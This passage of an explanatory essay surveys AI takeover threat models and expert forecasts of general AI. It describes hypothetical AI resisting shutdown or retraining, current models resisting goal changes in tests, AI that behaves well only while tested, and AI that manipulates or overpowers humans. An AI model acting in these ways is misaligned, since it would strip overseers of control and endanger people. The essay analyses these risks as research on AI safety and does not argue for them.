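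Human ideas may have stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have almost unlimited time. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player describes surprising the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a "human inspired" new move prepared well before the game. This is one player's account of a single move, but it suggests people can contribute for longer when they have time to prepare.

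The evidence from other tasks is much broader. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

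The average hides two opposite results. When humans were better than AI at a task, the team beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same type of experiment:

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Humans with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
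| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision.

Teams of humans and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. But in creative tasks, their gain over the better partner working alone was small enough to be due to chance. Only three experiments gave humans and AI separate parts of the job, so there is little evidence on whether a better division of labour would help.

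Most of these experiments used AI far weaker than today's, and the analysis left out tasks that people or AI could do only with the other's help. But more recent evidence from AI research fits the pattern. OpenAI's systems still often need people to step in on longer tasks, because people do some parts of the work better.

Once AI is better than humans at every part of running things, giving a human the final word will probably make the results worse. A society could decide to accept worse results. Democracies hold elections even though economists know more about economics than voters do. But a company whose rivals let AI decide would find worse results harder to accept, and this kind of competition drives the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

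### Would AI rather trade than fight?

Humans and AI might keep cooperating even if their goals conflicted, as long as both gained more from trading than from fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this would require giving AI some legal rights.

Under current law, AI is property. If a company discovers that a capable system has the wrong goals, it can switch the system off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with invented payoffs:

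| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it either if it already expected humans to shut it down.

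Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms it. Corporations already have these rights. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes would be small. In their model, each side earns 3 units from every trade. Attacking could win a side 5,000 units but would end all future trade, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than that.

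This calculation assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth a fraction x less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/x in total, which is more than 5,000 only if x is below 0.06%.

Fear has a similar effect. If each round carries a 0.1% risk that the other side will attack, trade earns about 3,000 on average before an attack, so striking first looks better. A fast takeoff would make both problems worse, because humans would know that the AI might soon be strong enough to win easily. Even in the most favourable version of the model, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, since neither side wants to be the only one that holds back. Salib and Goldstein hope granting the AI rights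 would help by showing it that humans intend to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had roughly equal abilities, and each group still had something the other wanted.

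The usual objection is that bargains fail when one side no longer needs the other. Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows how this could happen gradually. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning what was left. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful deal that gives them more. Now change the numbers so that the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%. The AI can expect about 94% from fighting, and humans about 5%. Peace is still better for both, but the AI has no reason to accept a deal that leaves humans with more than about 6%. In a vastly richer world, 6% might make all humans wealthy, but it wouldn't give them much influence.

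Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain. They also accept that trade depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, which frees all its computing power for primes. If it is short of energy, people who eat and heat their homes are using energy it needs, and it would do better to take the power supply. They add that a more powerful AI might solve the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. But it might also build robots that maintain its servers more cheaply than people could.

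Humans could try to ensure that AI would lose a lot by going to war with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Without those chips, the AI couldn't expand, but ordinary life could mostly continue. The system would protect people only as long as the AI couldn't disable it or make chips some other way.

Rights could also help an AI become too powerful to need a deal, since it could use its earnings to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI from improving itself without human oversight, copying itself freely, or buying weapons and political influence. The ban on unsupervised self-improvement would be hard to maintain during a fast takeoff, when companies use AI to build better AI as quickly as they can. Their proposal is more plausible if people have already slowed that process down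 or can still supervise it.

### AI that wants human direction

An AI that didn't need people could still involve them if its designers had given it that goal. People would then keep their role even if they were neither useful nor dangerous.

To keep humans involved, an AI would have to want people to know what they were choosing and to be free to change their minds later, even about the AI's own goals. Caring about people, as a mother cares for her baby in the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison, would not be enough, because an AI could look after people very well without asking them anything. Nor would wanting their approval, because the AI might learn to present every plan so attractively that nobody refused.

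During recursive self-improvement, this wish would have to pass from each system to the next. That would require at least three things:

- The current system has to want its successor to accept human direction, including when a more independent successor would do better research.
- The training has to produce that wish in the successor, rather than an ability to imitate it.
- People need a way to detect a failure that doesn't rely on the word of the system they are checking.

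Small failure rates add up over many steps. Liang calculates that a process with a 99% chance of success at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure. If each generation of AI had a 99% chance of keeping the wish for human direction, that wish would have about an 82% chance of lasting 20 generations. At 95% per generation, the chance would be only 36%.

This assumes nobody repairs failures. If people caught and fixed nine out of ten, the 99% system would have about a 98% chance of lasting 20 generations. But failures might become harder to detect as the systems became more capable, which happens in *AI 2027*.

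Salib and Goldstein point to tests in which current models resist attempts to change their goals. The same tendency could protect an AI's wish for human direction from tampering, but it could also protect a slightly wrong version of that wish from correction. An AI that truly wanted human direction would have to accept changes to its goals, so people with bad intentions could remove the wish altogether. Developers would have to decide whose corrections the AI should accept.

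### Approving decisions without understanding them

Even an AI that asked permission for everything might leave people with little real control, because a person with the authority to say yes or no can approve a decision without understanding it. To understand it, the person has to be able to predict roughly what would happen, notice what the proposal leaves out, and think of an alternative.

Suppose a committee has to approve every change to a company's most capable AI. The committee works 40 hours a week and receives two proposals a week, so it can spend 20 hours on each. If research becomes ten times as fast, it has two hours for each proposal, and if research becomes a hundred times as fast, it has 12 minutes. People would still approve every change, but they would mostly be approving a summary. The company could set up a hundred committees, but someone would still have to understand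 how all the changes fit together.

In Liang's model, humans must review some fixed share of the AI's work for their checks to be meaningful. Given the earlier figures for OpenAI's daily output and the speed of human thought, checking 1% of the tokens would take more than 400,000 people.

Automatic tests can do some of the checking by showing that a program meets its specification, but people still have to judge whether they wanted that specification. AI can also learn to guess what people want. In one of Liang's simulations, an AI that guessed correctly 99% of the time reduced human effort from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06, and most of what remained was checking. People would then be tempted to stop checking as well.

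Explanations from AI may help less than people hope. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings significantly affected how well teams of humans and AI performed. More capable AI may explain itself better, but it could also be better at making a bad decision sound reasonable.

People could protect their understanding by slowing down the decisions that matter most. They could require a minimum review time for changes to an AI's goals, for example, and study a random sample of smaller changes in depth. They could also keep enough human experts in practice to reverse a decision. All of this takes time, so companies would probably do it only if the law required all of them to.

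OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and Anthropic plans to monitor all of its AI development. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Hyperdimensional, goes further and argues that humans should control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact" and that laws should enforce this worldwide.

The same post distinguishes "weak recursion", in which AI is an important tool for building better AI, from "strong recursion", in which AI plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Its author sees plenty of evidence of the first and almost none of the second, and suspects that people still specify most of the tasks on which METR found faster progress at Anthropic. If so, people still have a real part in the work. But they could go on setting goals long after they had stopped understanding how AI reached them. For example, a manager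 could ask for a model that is twice as good at mathematics even if nobody at the company could follow what the AI did to build it.

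## Would AI treat humans as humans treat animals?

If people lost their say in decisions, their lives would depend on how AI chose to treat them. Humans already have this kind of power over other species, so writers have often used the treatment of animals to imagine life under AI, though they have drawn quite different conclusions.

### Horses, gorillas and chickens

Most of Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, is cheerful about this future. Butler expected machines to surpass people in power and self-control and to be free of greed, jealousy and ambition. He thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". He reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, just as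 people need farm animals.

Butler saw that this protection might not last. Machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he could barely imagine. Robots that built robots and ran their own factories would end that dependence. In his letter, he then abruptly called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he repeated the hopeful argument almost word for word, but attributed it to other people and presented their willingness to accept such a future as the danger.

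Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularised the *gorilla problem*. As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance about ten million years ago. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Gorillas now have almost no influence over their own future. According to Shortform's summary of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell likens their position to that of humans in a world with superior AI. The comparison is about control and doesn't imply cruelty. Gorillas are in danger of extinction even though most people wish them well.

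In a CNN interview reported by the Israeli news site Srugim, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared people to chickens. He argued that if AI were as far above people as people are above chickens, it would be too late to ask how to stop it from getting rid of people, so the task is to make sure it never wants to.

Hinton also used chickens to make a moral point at a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that people give chickens no rights because they think they are cleverer than chickens. He questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves rights, since humans may soon no longer be the most intelligent. An AI that treated people as they treat chickens would be following the same reasoning.

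### Why people treat animals so differently

A pet dog and a battery hen are both under human control, but they live very different lives because people want different things from them.

| Animals | Human motive | What AI would need in order to treat humans the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | Affection and company | A liking for humans in particular |
| Livestock | Meat, eggs and milk | A use for something that humans produce most cheaply |
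| Zoo animals | Curiosity, entertainment and conservation | An interest in watching or studying living humans |
| Protected wildlife | Love of nature, especially its attractive parts | A wish to preserve the world it came from |
| Species that lose their habitat | None towards the animals, because people only want the land | Any goal that uses a lot of land, energy or materials |

Pets have the best lives in the table. AI companies already train their systems to be pleasant to people, and this might develop into something like affection. But people bred wolves into pugs that struggle to breathe, and they often decide whether the pets they love can have young. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that to keep humans as pets, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than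 anything else it could make from the same atoms.

Livestock are safe from extinction as long as people want what they produce, but that does little for their welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Factory farms keep hens in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Breeders have produced chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. Even farmers who are closer to their cattle don't let them choose their mates. Companies are now trying to make beef without cows, which would remove the main reason for keeping most cattle. Butler's argument from dependence is therefore a much better reason to expect AI to keep humans alive than to expect it to treat them kindly.

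Zoos exist partly because people are curious about animals. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Elon Musk's company xAI plans to build AI that cares about truth and curiosity, in the hope that it would therefore find humans worth keeping. But a zoo needs only a few animals of each species. An AI that wanted to study people could keep a few thousand of them, or learn what it wanted from simulations. It would also have no reason to let them run their own affairs. Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario describes roughly this situation.

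Conservation can let animals live freely in their own habitat, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that people mostly protect the parts of nature they like. Pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With good enough technology, they might also alter the flies whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, so that the victims felt no pain. An AI with a similar love of nature might preserve humans but remove whatever it found ugly in them, such as loneliness or music.

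Habitat loss is the most worrying case, because people can cause it without having any opinion of the animals. A farmer can clear a forest without disliking the beetles in it or knowing they exist. Bostrom's paperclip maker would treat humans the same way. All the other treatments in the table require an AI to want something from humans or for them.

### How good is the comparison?

Humans' treatment of animals shows that a weaker species can end up at the mercy of a stronger one's goals. It is poor evidence about what AI's goals will be, because human goals come from an unusual history. Evolution gave people a taste for meat and a tendency to find big-eyed young animals appealing. AI doesn't eat, so it has no reason of its own to farm anything for food. It also may not inherit the sympathy that leads people to found animal shelters. But today's AI learns from an enormous amount of human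 writing, so it may pick up human attitudes, including kindness to the weak and the view that less intelligent creatures exist to be used.

Humans also shape the AI they build, an advantage that chimpanzees, as Carlsmith noted, never had over humans. Russell proposes using this advantage to build machines that are uncertain about their true objective. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argues that this uncertainty would make them easier to control and more willing to defer to people.

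An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an AI wants to do what is good for people and has a plan that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to them and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the AI asks first, and people reliably block the plan when it is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is higher than if it acts without asking. Gorillas could never give humans a reason like this to consult them.

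The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, asking raises the expected value only from 9.8 to 9.9, and even a small delay could outweigh that gain. Asking also helps only if people can tell a bad plan from a good one. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the more basic objection that developers "grow" AI with coarse methods, rather than designing it as engineers design a bridge, and can't choose precisely what it ends up wanting.

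Humans, unlike cows, can also talk. They can offer deals, make promises and threats, appeal to an AI's principles, and tell it what they want. This would help a great deal if the AI cared about them even slightly, since it wouldn't have to guess what a good human life is like. But language alone doesn't give anyone bargaining power. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky mentions the Native Americans, who could negotiate as well as the Europeans. They still lost their land, because their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land was. AI could also use language to manipulate people in ways that no farmer can manipulate a cow.

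### Why there might be nobody left to rule

Yudkowsky and Soares think the animal comparison is too optimistic. In their view, an unaligned superintelligence would probably drive humans extinct rather than keep them as livestock or pets, because keeping humans alive would serve almost none of its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that loves symmetry. It would have little reason to keep humans, even though they are fairly symmetrical and make a lot of car wheels, because it could arrange the atoms in their bodies into something far more symmetrical or use those atoms in factories that produce symmetrical objects more efficiently. Even if its notion of symmetry required humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about AI that values truth or beauty. They argue that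 keeping people happy, healthy and free is almost never the most efficient way to get anything else.

This explains why humans would be useless to such an AI, but not why they would die. Soares gives two reasons. The first is that the AI would have other uses for the resources humans need. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, for example, the Earth would freeze. The second is that it would have a reason to remove people deliberately, since humans had built one superintelligence and might build another that could threaten it.

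An AI with modest goals might not need all that energy. Yudkowsky replies that companies won't stop at an easygoing AI, because one that works harder on difficult problems would make them more money. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. This is a decent argument about competition between companies, but it doesn't show that every ambitious AI would have goals that require unlimited resources. For example, an AI could work extremely hard on a cure for cancer without needing all of the Sun's energy.

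The full argument also assumes that someone will build misaligned AI and that it will overpower humanity. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with alien drives might still refuse chances to take power, but he shares their alarm at the idea of relying on it.

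### The price of sparing humanity

If AI did take over, it might give up almost nothing by leaving people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. An AI with even a very slight preference for human survival might accept that loss.

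Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would lose little by leaving the Earth its sunlight, but denies that this is enough to make it do so. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for that light would lose the same fraction of its energy. That fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault at the time, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

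This is a good reply to people who think AI will leave the Earth alone simply because space is big. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who agrees that an AI with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them. The dispute is over how likely the AI is to have such a reason. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight one at perhaps 85%. The AI might care a little because of its training, or it might expect someone else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing humans. A commenter under his post puts the chance at only 10–15%, and argues that making AI care about humans in the right way would require alignment to go so well that there would be no takeover.

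The way humans treat animals provides some support for the higher estimate. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is a little over $100, and people spend vastly more than that on animals that are no use to them. Humans still wipe out species, but protecting those species often means giving up a noticeable amount of land or income. A superintelligence could protect humans with a much smaller share of what it owned. But humans are only one example, and they evolved as social animals that raise helpless young.

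A slight preference might also not be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at around 20%, so the chance that AI has a slight reason to spare people and that it suffices is:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month. An AI that dominated the world could wait, but one racing against rivals might fall behind if it left room for people, and one at war might lose everything through a short delay.

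Greenblatt then allows for stronger motives to protect people and for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction. Adding the chance that AI wants people dead, or kills them all to win or keep power, brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is:

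0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

All these figures assume that misaligned AI has already taken over, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. The figures are most useful for showing that a takeover wouldn't necessarily cause human extinction, and that it could still kill billions even if it didn't.

The survivors might not have much of a life, and might be kept more like animals in a zoo than in a nature reserve. Keeping human bodies alive takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so an AI that cared only slightly about people could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. Storing them as digital copies of their brains would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources.

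Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an AI that cares a little about humans. If it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might fulfil people's desires for revenge as well as for love. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about humans in the right way is a "narrow target".

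Their examples support this conclusion well but support extinction less well, because people survive in several of them. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt's death figures include people whom an AI has changed so much, without their informed consent, that they are effectively someone else. By that definition, an AI that edited loneliness out of everyone might count as having killed everyone.

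### The mother and the baby

Hinton's more hopeful comparison is to a baby and its mother, the one case he knew of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. According to Fortune (2025), he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI agents would seek survival and control, much as Bostrom had argued, so people can't count on dominating them. In an earlier interview, transcribed in Aldred's *New Hinton Interview*, he had compared humans in charge of superintelligence to three-year-olds in charge of adults, and said the adults would eventually get fed up.

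A baby has power over its mother only because she cares about it. Hinton wants AI to have an equally deep concern for humans, and he considers this the only good outcome. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." ABC Color reports his answer to the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and delete that concern. He argued that a mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose her maternal instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that really cared about people would have the same reason to keep its concern for them.

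The comparison does show that greater intelligence doesn't always lead the stronger party to dominate for its own benefit. Pets are a weaker example, since a cat can get its owner out of bed early in the morning.

But nobody knows how to give AI such an instinct. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said so too, though he thought it vital for researchers to work on the problem. Mothers care for their babies because, over millions of years, the babies of mothers who didn't were less likely to survive. Companies select AI systems for being useful and profitable, which may reward an AI as much for seeming to care as for actually caring. The instinct would also be hard to check for, because an AI might behave well only during tests. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests.

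Mothers also care more about their own children than about other people's. An AI that felt maternal only towards its owners or its own country might serve them by being ruthless to everyone else. Developers would have to make the AI care about all humans, including those who wanted to switch it off.

Even if the mother's instinct is perfect, the baby controls very little. It can get itself fed, but its mother decides where the family lives and what the baby eats, and she is right to ignore some of its demands. As her child grows up, a good mother prepares it to live without her and eventually lets it make its own decisions, but an AI that stayed far ahead of people might never think they were ready.

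## When do experts expect it, and how likely do they think it is?

Forecasts about advanced AI can address when general AI will arrive, how soon superintelligence will follow, how likely an intelligence explosion is, or how bad the result would be for humans. Forecasters have spent much more effort on the first question than on the others.

### When general AI arrives

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It released the results of its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, when AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

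The survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions from earlier rounds, so new wording doesn't explain the change.

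The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. It defines general AI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

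Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expect general AI much sooner. Both of their definitions require a single system to pass a set of tests, and the harder set includes a task for a robot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that forecasts of this kind have shortened from about 50 years to about five.

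The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought general AI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for.

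| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (1,580 in all) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms nine out of ten professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
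| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes the easier tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | General AI passes the harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI matches well-trained people on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say within five years or already here |
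| AI Futures Project, six authors | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't repair a pipe would meet the AI Futures Project's definition but not AI Impacts'. The AI Futures Project also assumes no deliberate slowdown, whereas AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. If a law halted AI development for ten years, both sets of dates would be too early, but that wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

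But definitions can't explain the gap in the AI Impacts survey between 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, not 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues treat the question about occupations as partly about deployment, which would make a later date reasonable, but as Portfolio reports it, the question is when automation becomes possible. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answer each question, so no individual has to notice the contradiction. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but perhaps participants picture surgeons and judges when they read "every occupation" and nothing as specific when they read "every task".

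Sarma and colleagues found that framing a question differently can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

Much of that disagreement is about whether recent trends will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey began in April 2026, the best AI could do tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate. If that length doubled every 131 days, as METR found it did for tasks at a 50% success rate between 2023 and 2025, it would reach eight hours around March 2027. All three groups therefore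 expected a considerable slowdown, while the AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up.

People who expect a slowdown may think that current methods will stop producing progress. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers said general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were sure that current methods are enough. Nobody can extrapolate the date of such a breakthrough from past trends.

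Forecasters are also more uncertain than a single median suggests. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only 2047 greatly overstates the researchers' confidence that general AI is decades away.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland and colleagues focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now expect it in 2027, assuming no slowdown. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

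They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
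| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the data comes from one company and several methods rely on METR's estimate. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If the true figure is much lower, several dates would move later.

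Another reason to doubt the February 2027 date is that in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the simulations that fit the latest estimate doesn't fix whatever went wrong. When they also required the simulations to match their estimate of the speed-up in May, the model gave later dates.

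The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and other authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

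One reason for the instability is that the model needs a measure of how close AI is to full automation. It originally used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what task length, if any, would let a company do without human programmers. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend, but this relies on rough estimates from the companies.

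Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. Ramez Naam objects more strongly, because OpenAI's records of real work show much slower growth than such forecasts predict.

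Paul Christiano, who has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, has become one of the most alarmed experts. He sees a reasonable chance that within six months AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He was speaking in a personal capacity and gave no percentage. Mother Jones calls his timing an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely years than months away. It adds that these people form a small circle (Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, whose own warnings are similar), so their forecasts may be less independent than they seem.

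### From general AI to superintelligence

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts about this gap. They gave a 50% chance that AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would arrive between 2040 and 2050. Once it existed, the median expert gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within 30. So most of them thought superintelligence would probably follow within a generation, but few thought a takeoff of two years or less was likely.

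AI Impacts asks researchers more directly about an explosion. Its surveys present the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct, as majorities had in earlier rounds.

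This doesn't mean most AI researchers expect an explosion soon. The question assumes AI already does nearly all the research, which many of them thought was decades away. It also covers all technology, so AI could improve explosively even if medicine and energy didn't advance ten times faster.

In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21% expected it within two years. The poll defined such AI as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Some respondents may have counted today's coding assistants, since only 6% thought superintelligence already existed. Another 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25.

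The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms every human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, puts the average expert's probability for this scenario at 23%. That figure may be unreliable, because a reader who checked the full report objected that the post misstates the answers.

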